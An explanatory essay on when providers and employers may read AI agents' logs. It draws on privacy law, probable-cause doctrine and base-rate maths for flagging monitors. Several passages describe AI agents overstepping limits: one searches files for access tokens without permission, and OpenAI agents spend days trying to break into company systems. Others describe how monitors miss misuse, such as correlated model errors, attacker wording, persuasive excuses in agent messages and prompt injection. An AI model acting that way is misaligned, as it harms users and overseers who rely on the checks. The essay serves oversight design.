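The current version also includes a signed log, still in beta, which customers can verify on their own systems. The log is append-only, so a customer could detect if someone later altered or removed an entry. Customers can't use the log to detect a view that was never recorded, so they depend on Anthropic's statement that its internal tools create an entry every time someone uses them to view covered content.

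Google offers its cloud customers a similar record. According to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, an entry can include the staff member's location and a specific reason, such as a customer support case number. A case number is better evidence than a general code because the customer can check whether the case exists.

### What American law requires of providers

The Fourth Amendment doesn't bind private companies, so it doesn't require a provider to have cause before its staff read a log. That could change if the police asked the company to search on their behalf, because the company might then be acting as the government's agent.

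The main federal statute on stored messages, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, also leaves providers a lot of freedom. It prohibits accessing stored communications without authorisation, but exempts access the provider has authorised. Its rules on disclosure are stricter. A provider that serves the public generally can't reveal the contents of communications to outsiders unless an exception applies, such as the user's consent, protection of the provider's rights or property, or an emergency that could lead to death or serious injury. The act therefore mostly limits whom an employee can tell about the shop's log after opening it.

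Congress wrote the act with email and rented computer storage in mind, and it is unclear how much of it applies to an agent's log. One of its protections covers data that a customer sends away for storage or processing, but only if the provider isn't authorized to access the contents to provide any other service. Terms that give staff broad permission to read logs might therefore also weaken the customer's protection against disclosure.

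A separate federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it. The law doesn't require them to search for it, though many do. The reporting duty creates an exception to even the strongest privacy promises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company still keeps images flagged as possible abuse material for manual review. A flag therefore leads directly to human review, whatever arrangement the customer has chosen.

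### What the police need

Police must meet a much stricter standard to get the same log from a provider, and the U.S. Supreme Court strengthened that standard in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant that required Google to produce anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. They narrowed the list in stages until Google identified three users, including Okello Chatrie.

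The Court held 6–3 that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail*). *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) had already protected longer records of a phone's movements, and the question in *Chatrie* was whether a few hours of data were protected too (UNC School of Government, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*). The government argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by letting Google store the information. The Court rejected this use of the third-party doctrine because people who turn on location tracking don't share their movements with Google in the ordinary sense of wanting it to see them.

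The majority in *Chatrie* did not decide whether the warrant had enough probable cause or was specific enough, and left both issues to the lower courts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on how strong the evidence must be when a search begins with a place or a pattern instead of a suspect.

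The case concerned location history, which the Court compared to emails and documents that people store on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. An agent's log often contains such emails and documents, so police would probably need a warrant to demand one, while the provider's employees need only follow company policy to read it. Once an employee has read a log and reported it, the private-search doctrine from the hash-match cases may allow police to read the same parts without a warrant. A loose company policy can therefore also weaken the customer's protection against the state.

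### Data protection in Europe

European law is more demanding because it applies directly to companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, including storing or opening a log. Its data-minimisation principle limits the data used to what is necessary for the purpose. A reviewer who could judge the login from a few steps would find it hard to justify opening the whole mailbox.

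A provider that reads logs to detect misuse would probably rely on the legal basis called legitimate interests. The provider must have a genuine interest, reading the logs must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people in the log must not outweigh it. Those people's reasonable expectations are relevant. The engineer might expect a provider to check for misuse, but the shopper may not know that the provider exists.

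The email about the colleague's operation contains health data, which the GDPR gives extra protection. A legitimate interest alone doesn't permit the provider to use it. The provider would also need one of a short list of additional grounds, such as explicit consent, which the colleague never gave.

It may also be unclear which company has to justify the reading. For Claude for Work, Anthropic describes the business customer as the controller, which decides how the data may be used, and itself as the processor, which follows the customer's instructions. But a provider that opens a log to enforce its own rules is arguably deciding the purpose itself, which would make it a controller for that reading and require it to have its own legal basis. The GDPR doesn't set a probability that a flag must reach, but it gives providers an incentive to wait for a trigger, because they can more easily show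 that reading a log was necessary if they had a specific reason to open it.

### When the employer reads the log

The shop may read the log before any provider does. Anthropic allows customers of Claude for Work to export their users' conversations, and an employer investigating a strange database login would probably start with those. US federal law leaves employers considerable room to do this. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts intercepting messages but has broad exceptions for employers' own devices and systems, as Adem, Mitchell and Pontious explain in *Employee Privacy in the Age of AI Monitoring*.

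The leading Supreme Court cases involve public employers, which the Fourth Amendment binds. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), officials at a state hospital searched the office of a psychiatrist they suspected of misconduct. The justices did not require a warrant or probable cause. The lead opinion required the search to be reasonable both at its start and in its scope. A search would usually be reasonable at its start if there were reasonable grounds to suspect that it would turn up evidence of work-related misconduct.

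*City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010) shows that an employer may not need to suspect employees of wrongdoing before reading their messages. A Californian city reviewed text messages on a police officer's work pager to find out whether its monthly message limit was too low. The Supreme Court upheld the review because it had a legitimate work purpose and wasn't excessively intrusive. The city had looked at only two months of messages and removed those sent off duty. However, an appeals court had found that the company running the pager service broke the Stored Communications Act by giving the city the transcripts, since the city paid for the service but had neither sent nor received the messages. The Supreme Court left that finding in place.

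Employers don't automatically have the right to read everything on their equipment. Adem and colleagues describe *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), in which New Jersey's highest court protected an employee's emails to a lawyer sent from a company laptop. The employer's monitoring policy was ambiguous, and the court did not treat it as consent. An agent that searches a mailbox could easily copy such an email into a log without anyone intending it.

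The European Court of Human Rights places more weight on warning people in advance. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had monitored an engineer's work messaging account and read his messages to his brother and fiancée. It had banned personal use of its computers, but the Romanian courts had not established whether he knew beforehand that it might read the contents of his messages. The Court found a violation of his right to private life. It also said that reading the contents of messages needs a stronger justification than monitoring their flow.

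Two years later, in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*, the same court accepted surveillance without full warning. After finding large gaps between stock and sales, a supermarket manager installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones over the checkouts. Staff knew only about the visible ones. The hidden cameras ran for ten days, few people watched the footage, and the company dismissed several workers for theft. The Court found no violation of their privacy, partly because the company reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had suffered substantial losses. It added that the slightest suspicion would not have been enough.

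The manager suspected theft at the checkouts but didn't know which workers were stealing, and the cameras recorded everyone who worked there, innocent or not. Similarly, an employer with good evidence that somebody is misusing a shared coding agent might have to open several engineers' logs to find the one responsible.

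## How strong must the evidence be?

To set a standard of evidence, a company has to know how often its monitor's flags are right. That depends partly on the quality of the monitor, but more on the base rate, the share of all logs that contain a violation. When violations are rare, even a very good monitor flags mostly innocent logs.

### What a flag proves

Suppose a provider has a million logs, of which 100 contain a real violation. Its monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other logs, so it flags 90 logs that contain a violation and about 1,000 that don't. A reviewer who opens a flagged log at random has about an 8% chance of finding a violation. This percentage is the monitor's precision, the share of flagged logs that contain a real violation.

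Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that works for any monitor. It divides the chance that a log contains a violation and sets off the monitor by the chance that a log sets off the monitor at all. With a base rate of 0.0001, the calculation is:

precision = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083

The flag is still strong evidence. A log with a violation is 900 times as likely to set off the monitor as a log without one (90% against 0.1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of a violation by 900. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so the flag raises them to only about 1 to 11.

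People tend to overlook the starting odds, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied the idea to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. One of its examples is a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones.

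Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software, and the same is true of the monitor in the example. Even if it caught all 100 violations, its precision would rise only from 8% to 9%. To reach 50% precision, it could flag no more than 90 innocent logs, or about one in 11,000 (0.009%).

The same monitor would be much more precise if violations were common. If 10,000 of the million logs contained one, it would flag 9,000 of those and about 990 innocent logs, for a precision of 90%. A provider therefore can't expect the precision it measures on a test full of staged violations to hold for its customers' ordinary work.

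### Adding a second check

A second monitor could reduce false flags by checking the first one's flags. If it is as good as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real violations but only about one of the 1,000 false flags. Precision would rise from 8% to 99%, but the number of missed violations would also rise, from 10 to 19.

The provider could instead count a log as flagged if either monitor flags it. The monitors would catch 99 of the 100 violations, but they would also flag about 2,000 innocent logs, and precision would fall below 5%.

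Two language models are likely to make related mistakes. They have usually learned from much of the same text, and the provider may have given them the same description of a violation. If the second model sees the first one's explanation, it may simply accept it. An attacker who finds wording that gets past one model may also get past a closely related model.

Other mistakes come from the log itself. If a manager had approved the use of the password but the online shop's log has no record of it, every model that reads only the log is likely to make the same mistake, however different the models are.

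The table shows how much this matters. The figures for the similar model and for the outside check are invented for illustration.

| Second check | Violations still flagged | Innocent logs still flagged | Precision | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| The same monitor, giving the same answers again | 90 | 1,000 | 8% | 10 |
| A similar model that repeats half of the false flags | 85 | 500 | 15% | 15 |
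| A weaker check that uses outside information | 81 | 100 | 45% | 19 |
| An equally good monitor with unrelated mistakes | 81 | 1 | 99% | 19 |

The weaker check wrongly confirms one innocent log in ten, a high error rate for a monitor. It still improves precision far more than the similar model does, because its mistakes have a different cause. At the shop, the weaker check could be a short program that looks up whether anyone had given the agent permission to use the password.

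A company can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how security teams waste money if they act on every alarm but make the detector useless if they ignore them, and it proposes policies based on waiting times. Waiting to read an agent's log could reveal whether the suspicious conduct continues, but an agent that is still running might do more damage in the meantime.

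### Does a score of 90% mean 90%?

Many monitors give a score as well as a flag. The score can be read as a probability only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its scores match real frequencies. For example, nine in ten of the logs that a calibrated monitor scores at 90% contain a violation. A language model can write "90% likely" even if nobody has compared its scores with what reviewers found.

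A monitor that is calibrated in one setting can be badly wrong in another. Suppose its developers tested it on logs, half of which contained violations, and found that nine in ten logs scored at 90% did contain one. The contents of those logs had multiplied the odds of a violation by nine, from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1. Among the million logs in the example, the same factor moves the odds from 1 to 9,999 up to about 1 to 1,111, so a score of 90% would mean a chance of violation of less than one in a thousand.

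Developers can correct for this if they know the real base rate, but they often have to guess it because they can't count the violations the monitor missed. A more direct method is to group past flags by score and record how many in each group turned out to be real. A company might find, for instance, that 15% of its highest-scoring flags were real, and could use that figure instead of the model's score.

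Estimating a monitor's precision takes a lot of reading. If reviewers open 50 flagged logs and find four violations, the best estimate of precision is 8%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 3% to 19%. A company that requires at least 5% couldn't yet be sure that its flags met the threshold. The estimate also goes out of date when the provider changes the monitor or users start giving agents different work.

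### Proving that a detector works

The U.S. Supreme Court considered what counts as proof of a detector's reliability in *Florida v. Harris* (2013). In 2006, Officer William Wheetley stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate, and Wheetley's dog Aldo signalled drugs at the driver's door. Wheetley found none of the drugs Aldo was trained to detect, but he found ingredients for making methamphetamine. When he later stopped Harris again, Aldo gave the same signal and Wheetley found nothing of interest.

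Florida's highest court wanted records of how often the dog had been wrong in the field, but Wheetley had kept records only of alerts that led to arrests. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the police and explained in its opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, why field records can mislead. If a dog misses drugs in a car, the police usually don't search the car and never learn of the mistake. If the dog alerts and the police find nothing, it may have correctly smelled drugs that were no longer there.

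The Court preferred controlled tests, in which the organisers know where the drugs are. It held that if a dog has passed such a test, a court can presume that its alert gives probable cause, unless other evidence conflicts. The defendant must be able to challenge the test or the particular alert. The Court refused to impose a fixed checklist.

A provider can test a monitor similarly by planting violations in a set of logs and counting how many the monitor finds. Harris's lawyers asked whether Aldo's handler had known where the drugs were and might have given the dog hints, but they raised this too late for the Court to consider. Developers can give a monitor a similar advantage by adjusting it on the same logs they later use to test it. Aldo's certificate had also expired, and he had earned it with a different handler, though he and Wheetley had since trained together. A monitor's test results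 may likewise stop being valid when the provider changes the underlying model or its instructions.

But a controlled test can't establish precision, because precision depends on the base rate in real use. The monitor in the example would do very well in a test, yet about 11 in 12 of its flags in real use would be wrong. This problem is probably less severe for a dog that sniffs a car whose driver already seems nervous than for a monitor that scans every log.

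Field records are also more useful for logs than for dogs, because a smell leaves no record. A reviewer who opens the shop's log can see whether the agent used the password at step 31, although it may be harder to tell whether the agent had permission. A provider therefore needs tests to estimate how many violations its monitor misses, and field records to learn how often its flags are right.

### When is a log worth reading?

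Precision measures how likely a violation is, but a company still has to decide how high that likelihood must be before someone reads the log. It can do this by weighing the downsides of reading the log against the harm that reading it might prevent.

Let p be the chance that a log contains a violation. Reading the log costs r in the reviewer's time. If the log is innocent, the reading also has a privacy cost, v. If the log contains a violation that would do harm H, the reading prevents that harm with probability d. On average, reading is worthwhile when the expected harm prevented is greater than the expected cost:

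p × H × d > r + (1 − p) × v

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > (r + v) / (H × d + v)

The table uses r = $50 throughout. All its figures are illustrative, especially the privacy cost, since nobody can say exactly how much the colleague values a stranger not reading about her operation.

| Harm (H) | Privacy cost (v) | Chance that reading prevents the harm (d) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
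| $20,000 | $500 | 0.5 | About 5% |
| $1 million | $500 | 0.5 | About 0.1% |
| $20,000 | $0 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| $10,000 | $500 | 0.5 | 10% |
| $20,000 | $500 | 0.05 | About 37% |

A flag from the example's monitor, at 8%, would justify reading a log if the harm at stake were $20,000 but not if it were $10,000. The row with no privacy cost could describe a log from one of the provider's own tests, and its threshold is about a tenth of the threshold for a customer's log.

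In the last row, the reviewer probably arrives after the damage is done, so only strong evidence would justify reading the log, although a company might also value what it could learn for next time. A company should count only the harm that reading prevents beyond what software could prevent alone. If pausing the agent would stop the harm, there is less reason to read its log.

The reviewer's time may also cost more than $50. When logs are waiting in a queue, r should include the harm that the reviewer could have prevented by reading another log first, which raises the threshold for every log in the queue.

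Lerner (2003), in *The Reasonableness of Probable Cause*, proposed nearly the same formula for police searches but left out the cost of the officer's time. The formula is based on Judge Learned Hand's rule for negligence, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the accident it would prevent. In Lerner's example, police have a 20% chance of finding evidence of tax fraud among a suspect's private papers. A conviction is worth $100,000 and the intrusion costs $50,000. The expected benefit is $20,000 (20% of $100,000) and the expected cost is $40,000 (80% of $50,000), so the search would be unreasonable.

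Lerner counted the loss of privacy only when a search finds nothing, because the Supreme Court recognises no privacy interest in contraband. This doesn't fit an agent's log well, since the shopper and the colleague lose some privacy even if the agent did misuse the password. Counting the loss for every log read changes the threshold to (r + v) / (H × d), which raises the first result in the table from 5.2% to 5.5%. The change is small because nearly all the logs read at such a low threshold show no misuse, so the loss was already counted for them.

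### The numbers judges give

American judges seem to have a much higher threshold in mind. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reported a survey that asked all federal judges to express legal standards as percentages. On average, the 166 judges who gave a figure for probable cause put it at 44.5%, and the 164 who gave one for reasonable suspicion put it at 29.6%.

The judges' answers varied a lot around these averages. For probable cause, they ranged from 10% to 90%, though most were between 30% and 60%. The average for "reasonable cause" was 40.7%, lower than for probable cause, although the Supreme Court treats the two as the same standard. One judge gave no figure for reasonable suspicion, saying he had never heard of it.

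Several judges objected to using percentages at all. One complaint was that a percentage is only the "multiplier", and a judge doesn't know what to multiply it by. The threshold formula supplies that quantity, the harm that a search might prevent.

The formula can also be applied to the judges' averages. If the officer's time costs nothing, a threshold of 45% implies that a successful search is worth about 1.2 times the privacy cost of a fruitless one, and a threshold of 30% implies that it is worth about 2.4 times that cost. In the $20,000 example, reading a log with a violation prevents an average of $10,000 in harm, 20 times the assumed privacy cost of $500. If reading a customer's log were as serious as searching a home, with a privacy cost of perhaps $10,000, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 50%. Much of the disagreement about thresholds may therefore be about how much privacy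 is worth.

At least one judge has set a lower threshold. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause* quotes a concurring opinion by Judge Danny Boggs, who thought that probable cause required more than a 5% or 10% chance, but not necessarily more than 50%. Boggs imagined a drug dealer with three cars, exactly one of which held the proceeds of a sale. If probable cause meant more than 50%, police could never get a warrant to search all three.

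The Volokh Conspiracy answered that the place to be searched would normally be the whole property, where the chance of finding the evidence was 100%. A large enough area always contains evidence of some crime, which is why a warrant has to describe a particular place. The post also cited studies in which about 90% of search warrants turned up the evidence sought. This suggests that police usually have much more than Boggs's minimum when they apply for a warrant, though it doesn't mean the law requires 90%.

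The size of the search matters for logs too. Suppose that each of five logs from one engineer has an independent 3% chance of containing a violation, so the chance that at least one does is about 14%. With a fixed threshold of 10%, a reviewer could not read any of the logs separately but could read all five together. The formula avoids this result because reading five logs takes five times as much time and intrudes five times as much on privacy. For a $20,000 harm, its threshold for the group is 22%, which is higher than the 14% chance of finding a violation.

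A high formal threshold also doesn't guarantee careful decisions. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) studied more than 33,000 warrant applications in Utah, where judges receive and approve them electronically. The judges approved more than 93% on the first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one warrant in ten within a minute of opening it.

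The high approval rate might only mean that police apply when they have good evidence. The speed is more worrying, because after accounting for the length and complexity of the applications, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges probably didn't read many of them carefully or in full. In a random sample of approved warrants, they also found cases where the review had clearly failed. A company could have the same problem if its approvers clicked through a queue of flags. Comparing approved readings with what the reviewers found would show whether the approvers were applying the standard.

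### The argument against using a number

Kerr (2011), in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause*, argued that judges would be less accurate if probable cause were defined as a number. A warrant application describes the evidence police found. It usually leaves out the investigations that found nothing and always leaves out the ones police chose not to try.

In Kerr's example, police want to search one dormitory room at Harvard for marijuana. Their only evidence is a reliable study showing that 60% of the rooms contain it. Most people feel uneasy about approving the search, even though 60% seems high enough. Kerr then adds two facts that the police left out. An undercover investigation had linked half of the rooms to drugs, but not this one. Police also had a cheap device that could detect marijuana from outside the door, but they hadn't used it. Both facts lower the chance that this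 room contains marijuana to below 60%.

Kerr thinks the initial unease was rational, because the judge sensed that something was missing. A numerical threshold would encourage the judge to compare 60% with the required figure and ignore that feeling. People can also choose the wrong number. In a well-known puzzle that Kerr borrows, a witness who identifies taxi colours correctly 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. If only 15% of the city's taxis are blue, the chance that this one was blue is about 41% rather than 80%.

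These are good reasons not to treat a monitor's score as enough on its own to justify reading a log. Someone who wants to open the shop's log should have to report any check that cleared it, along with the flag. The approver should also ask why a reviewer chose this log over the other thousand that the monitor flagged.

Still, Kerr's argument is weaker for a monitor than for the police. A judge sees separate investigations and can't easily reconstruct the steps missing from them. A provider can record every automated check, including those that found nothing, and count how thousands of similar flags turned out. That gives an approver a measured figure to adjust for the facts of a particular log.

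### How many innocent people a threshold affects

*Hassle* (Bambauer, 2015) changes Kerr's example so that police want to search every dormitory room at Harvard. With 6,000 students and drugs in 60% of the rooms, they would search about 2,400 innocent students. The chance of finding drugs in any one room is the same as in Kerr's example, but searching every room burdens every innocent person on campus.

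Bambauer therefore distinguishes the hit rate, the share of searches that find evidence, from the hassle rate, the share of innocent people who are searched. The Harvard plan has a hit rate of 60% and a hassle rate of 100%. If reviewers read every log that the example's monitor flags, their hit rate is 8%, but they read only 0.1% of the innocent logs.

When violations are common, even a monitor with high precision can lead reviewers to read many innocent logs. Suppose that 50,000 of the million logs broke some minor rule, and a monitor flagged 45,000 of them along with 5,000 innocent logs. Its precision would be 90%, but reviewers would read five times as many innocent logs as with the original monitor. A precision requirement alone would favour this monitor even though it intrudes on more innocent people.

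Low false-flag rates also add up for people who use agents often. If an engineer's agents produce 2,000 logs a year and each innocent log has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag that year is about 86%. In practice, false flags would probably affect some people more than others. A database administrator's ordinary work may look suspicious every week, while somebody who only edits documents might never set off the monitor.

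Bambauer argues that repeated searches are especially harmful because they wear away a person's trust. Lerner suggested multiplying the privacy harm for someone whom police have already searched several times. A provider could similarly require more evidence before reading the logs of a customer whose recent flags were all false. But an attacker could build up a harmless record first and then misuse the extra protection.

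Bambauer also suggested that police limit the burden by choosing at random among people who meet the standard of suspicion. A provider could choose which flagged logs to read the same way, which would also prevent reviewers from picking the customers who interested them. But random selection would give a flag about a stolen database the same chance of review as one about a minor rule violation, so it makes most sense among flags of similar seriousness.

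### One threshold or several?

A single threshold is easy to explain and audit. Customers know what protection they have, and a reviewer can't get around it by describing a case as unusually serious. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Dunaway v. New York* (1979), where it called probable cause a "single, familiar standard."

A single threshold doesn't suit every kind of harm. Under the assumptions in the first row of the threshold table, the threshold should be 5% for a $20,000 harm, about 37% for a $2,000 harm, and about 0.1% for a $1 million harm. A company that used 5% for everything would read too many logs over minor breaches and too few when it suspected something dangerous.

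Lerner illustrated the problem with the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, whom FBI agents in Minneapolis arrested for an immigration violation less than a month before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The agents had a tip from a flight instructor and information from French intelligence, and wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters refused to approve a warrant application. Coleen Rowley, the Minneapolis office's chief lawyer, later wrote that she had thought the evidence made a crime more likely than not. Lerner doubted that the evidence was that strong, but argued that less should have been required because the suspected crime was so grave.

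Under a single standard, a decision about minor cases can also apply to serious ones. In *United States v. Soyka* (1968), an appeals court invalidated an arrest for a minor drug offence. Judge Henry Friendly dissented, warning that the same strict standard would in theory apply when police were trying to find a kidnapped child. A provider could make the same mistake by raising its threshold for every kind of violation after customers complained that their logs were read over trivial breaches.

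Slobogin (1998), in *Let's Not Bury Terry*, proposed a proportionality principle, under which the justification for a search should roughly match how intrusive it is. *Do We Need a New Fourth Amendment?*, a review of Slobogin's later book, explains that courts would first judge how intrusive a technique is and then set the required level of certainty. *The Fourth Amendment's Hidden Intrusion Doctrine* argues that the Supreme Court already does some of this without admitting it. In the formula, Slobogin's principle means raising the threshold as v increases. Lerner would also lower it as H increases, which is more controversial.

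In *Llaguno v. Mingey* (1985), Judge Richard Posner wrote that probable cause depends on the gravity of the crime, and especially on the danger that it will soon happen again. After a shooting spree that left four people dead, police had searched a house for two armed suspects on thin evidence and detained the ten people inside. Three judges dissented, calling Posner's view "dangerous" because it could harm civil liberties.

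Their worry is even more serious for AI systems, because people can imagine almost unlimited harm from them. In the original example, the monitor misses 10 violations among about 999,000 unflagged logs, so each of these logs has about a one in 100,000 chance of containing a violation. With a privacy cost of $500, the formula would justify reading every one of them if the harm from a violation exceeded about $110 million. Anyone who believes an agent might help cause a catastrophe can easily suggest a larger figure.

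Some of this comes from misusing the formula. If p is the chance of any violation, H has to be the average harm from a violation, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Suppose 1% of violations of some type cause $1 million in damage and the rest cause $1,000. The average is $10,990 and the threshold is about 9%, so an 8% flag would fall just short. A reviewer who used the worst case would get a threshold of 0.1%, nearly a hundred times too low.

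Careful averaging doesn't fully answer the objection, because the average still depends on someone's estimate of the worst outcomes. It would be safer for a company to sort violations into a few categories and set a threshold for each in advance, so that a reviewer couldn't invent a larger harm to justify opening a particular log. Ohm (2010), in *Probably Probable Cause*, asks whether laws that match levels of certainty to levels of privacy rely on false precision. The spread of answers in McCauliff's survey suggests they might, and is a good reason to keep the number of categories small.

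The company could also set a minimum probability of harm, such as 1%, that applied however large the possible harm was. Nobody could then open a customer's log merely by describing a terrible outcome. However, a log with a 0.5% chance of a $1 million harm would go unread, even though the formula would justify reading it.

Justice Robert Jackson considered a similar exception in a 1949 dissent. If a child had been kidnapped, he would have tried hard to uphold a roadblock where police searched every car leaving the neighbourhood, even without probable cause for any one of them. He would not have done so to recover "a few bottles of bourbon." In a comparable emergency, a provider could announce a search of a whole class of logs and explain why it was necessary, without lowering the evidence needed to single out one customer.

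## What should count as a warning sign, and how much may the reviewer then read?

A company that requires, say, a 5% chance of a violation still has to decide what counts as evidence of one. The evidence might be something the agent did, something it wrote in its reasoning, a pattern across several sessions, or a report from an employee or user. These differ mainly in how easily a second person can check them.

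### Actions

At the online shop, suspicious actions would include opening credentials that the repair didn't need, switching off the database's logging, and sending customer records to an outside address. Many honest repairs involve opening a settings file that contains a password, but very few involve switching off logging, so switching it off is much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they take effect. By default it has more than twenty rules about what to block, including mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs and scanning credential stores for usable tokens. According to Anthropic, an agent might do something dangerous because it is overeager to help, makes an honest mistake, is misaligned, or has been hijacked by planted instructions it read (prompt injection). The classifier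 blocks the action in all four cases, so it doesn't need to determine the agent's motive.

A trigger for human review can work the same way. In an incident from Anthropic's records that closely resembles the shop's, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens without asking permission. Anthropic's classifier would block that search even if the agent was trying to help, because the tokens might belong to a different task.

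The hard part is usually judging whether the user gave permission. In Anthropic's test on 52 real overeager actions, the classifier let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A person reading the log could make the same mistake, especially if someone gave or refused permission outside the log.

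One ambiguous action is also a weak warning sign in a long session. In a sample of 10,000 real actions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If an agent takes 100 harmless actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about one in three. Anthropic lets the agent try a safer route after a block and calls in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. A provider could similarly wait for repeated ambiguous actions before responding, but respond at once to an action that has few innocent explanations.

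### Written reasoning

Reasoning text can reveal a plan even when each step looks ordinary, sometimes before the agent has done any damage. Anthropic therefore regards checks on reasoning and actions as complementary.

But an agent can misbehave without writing down why. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that even readable, faithful reasoning helps only if a monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that testing by the UK AI Security Institute suggests many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

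Reasoning that makes the agent look innocent deserves less weight than reasoning that makes it look guilty. Anthropic hides the agent's own messages from its classifier because they could contain persuasive excuses, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved. A statement like "Nobody gave me this password, but I'll use it" is more credible because it doesn't excuse the agent. But the next line might be "No, I should ask first," so a monitor that quoted only the first line would mislead whoever had to approve reading the log.

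Under a reasonable rule, an agent's suspicious reasoning would be enough to justify a pause or more automated checks, but a person could read the log's contents only if the agent had also taken a matching action. The rule would need an exception for an explicit plan to cause serious harm, because the harm could be done before anyone read the log.

### Patterns and reports

Some violations are visible only across several sessions. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes how OpenAI's internal agents spent several days trying to get into computer systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In such a campaign, the only sign in any one log might be a failed login or an odd question about a server.

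A pattern in one account's actions is different from a resemblance to people who have broken the rules. Rich's *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016) examines police software that looks for correlations between innocent conduct and crime. A provider's software might similarly find that accounts active at 3 a.m. break the rules unusually often. Even if the correlation were real, it would cast suspicion on every engineer who works nights. American courts have generally refused to treat such statistics alone as grounds for suspecting a particular person. A trigger based on a pattern should therefore list what this account's agents did, and in which logs.

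Reports from people can supply facts that no log contains, such as a manager's statement that nobody had approved a login. They may add less when a good monitor is already running. OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding logs over five months and, according to IT Brief UK, flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported and others they hadn't. But employees probably report the more obvious cases, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches subtle ones.

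A report can also be malicious. A competitor or former colleague might complain about the engineer to get someone to read the shop's logs. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a similar risk in *Alabama v. White* (1990), where it let police stop a car on an anonymous tip because they had first confirmed some of what the caller said. A provider can use software to do much of this checking. If someone reports an unauthorised login on Tuesday, a program can check, before anyone opens the log, whether the agent logged in that day.

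### The monitor as an informant

Legal scholars have compared crime-predicting software with police informants. Ferguson's *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion* (2012) discussed such software alongside tips from anonymous and known informants, and *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms* drew the same analogy for predictive policing at the US border. The comparison arguably suits a monitor better, because a monitor reports on what has already happened.

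Before *Gates*, American courts assessed informants with the Aguilar–Spinelli test, named after Supreme Court decisions from 1964 and 1969. An officer who relied on an informant had to tell the judge how the informant knew the information and why he or she was credible. In *Aguilar v. Texas*, police had sworn only that a credible person had given them reliable information about drugs in a house. The Court held the warrant invalid because the judge had no way to assess whether the person was credible or the information reliable.

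Both questions can easily be adapted to a monitor. To show the basis for a warning, the monitor should cite the steps it relied on, quote the relevant commands and state which parts of the log it could see. A warning is first-hand evidence if the monitor examined the engineer's instructions and the agent's commands, but hearsay if it saw only another model's summary.

To show how reliable the monitor is, the company should state how often reviewers confirmed its earlier flags of the same kind. An overall average could mislead, since a monitor might be excellent at detecting logins but poor at determining whether anyone had allowed them.

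*Gates* let a detailed account make up for doubts about an informant. That is riskier with a language model, which can produce convincing detail about something that never happened. But a simple program can check whether the quoted command appears at step 31.

In *Gates*, the Supreme Court also stopped treating the two questions as separate requirements, partly because ordinary people who give tips rarely explain how they know, and nobody can check an anonymous caller's track record. But a monitor's developers can make it cite its evidence and can measure its accuracy, so a company has good reason to require answers to both questions, as several American states still do for informants.

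A flag that passes the test may still not justify reading the logs. Rich argued that if software's output can't establish suspicion by itself, it has to be weighed with all the other circumstances.

### A fixed list or the reviewer's judgment

A company could publish a closed list of triggers, or let reviewers decide what looks suspicious enough. Lawyers call the first a rule and the second a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, observed that rules usually take more work to create than standards but less to apply. Writing a good list of triggers would take a lot of work, but the company would do most of it once and then apply the list to thousands of flags.

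Kaplow also argued that people's conduct is more likely to reflect the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them. If the shop knew that using a borrowed password triggers a review, it could give the agent its own login. A list also makes readings easier to audit, because an auditor can check whether the listed event happened. But a clear list would also help an attacker choose actions that aren't on it.

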